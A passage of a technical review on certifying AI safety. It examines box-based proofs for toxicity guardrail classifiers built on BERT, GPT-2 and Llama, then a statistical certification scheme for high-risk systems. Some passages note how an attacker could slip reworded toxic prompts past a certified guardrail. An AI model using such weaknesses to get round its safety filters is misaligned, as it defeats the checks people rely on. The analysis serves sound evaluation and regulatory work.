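The three trained guardrails were based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and every box failed the check. Splitting the prompts into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster didn't help. Some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold, and a box that contains such a prompt can't pass. Running the classifier on the prompts is enough to find these low scores. A box without such a prompt could still fail because it includes hidden states that no real prompt produces.

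Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian distributions to the hidden states and calculated what share of the probability mass scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced missed prompts against false alarms, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raised its share to 100% after rounding, although some known toxic prompts still scored below 0.13. At that setting, 37% of the flagged test prompts were harmless.

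These percentages describe the fitted distribution, and an attacker would look for prompts that the distribution represents badly. Llama was the most accurate of the three classifiers on test prompts, but its single box contained only 23% of the held-out toxic prompts.

Even a successful proof would show only that the guardrail blocks any prompt whose hidden state falls in the box. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the network, which computes that hidden state, so a reworded toxic prompt could fall outside the box. The proof adds nothing for a prompt the evaluator already has, because computing the prompt's score is as easy as checking whether its hidden state is in the box.

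### Statistical certificates in AI regulation

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that AI laws require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe but don't give a number for acceptable risk or a method for measuring it. They propose a two-stage certificate. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then tests the system, without needing access to its internals, and passes if an upper bound on the failure rate is within the limit. The developer must repeat the test whenever the system or its use changes materially.

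Their example is an emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. The authority gives each condition its own failure limit, weighted by how often cars encounter it. The total must not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure used for aircraft. The example illustrates the procedure and includes no measured failure rate.

The tests use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of one image and records the highest score that any wrong label gets on each copy. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and transforms them if they don't. It then uses the normal curve to calculate the probability that a wrong label's score crosses a threshold. gRoMA averages the results over many images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

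Neither tool is suited to a limit of 10⁻⁹. A normal curve reaches that probability six standard deviations above its mean, while a sample of a thousand altered copies typically reaches only about three. The normality check therefore can't test the part of the curve that determines the answer. In an earlier comparison on small aircraft networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1%, but that agreement doesn't show that RoMA is accurate at one in a billion.

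Hoeffding's margin shrinks only as 1/√N, so reducing it to 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. The zero-failure rule needs about 4.6 billion images and doesn't assume a normal distribution. The limit is also stated per hour, while both tools measure a probability per image, so the developer would have to work out how errors on single images combine over an hour of driving.

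Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures and so certify an unsafe system. Their certificate also covers only accidental failures, not deliberate attacks. That limit is reasonable for scratches on a lens, but it leaves out much of the risk from a chatbot whose users choose the prompts. For language models, even random typing errors often produce scores that fail the normality check, and in those cases the formal guarantee does not apply.

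The first stage doesn't depend on these tools. An authority could fix the failure-rate limit and the input distribution and accept a binomial bound instead. At a limit of 10⁻⁴, a developer would need about 46,000 independent test inputs without a failure. The evaluator could then state with 99% confidence that at most one input in 10,000 from the published distribution causes a failure. Anyone able to run the system could repeat the test on fresh inputs.
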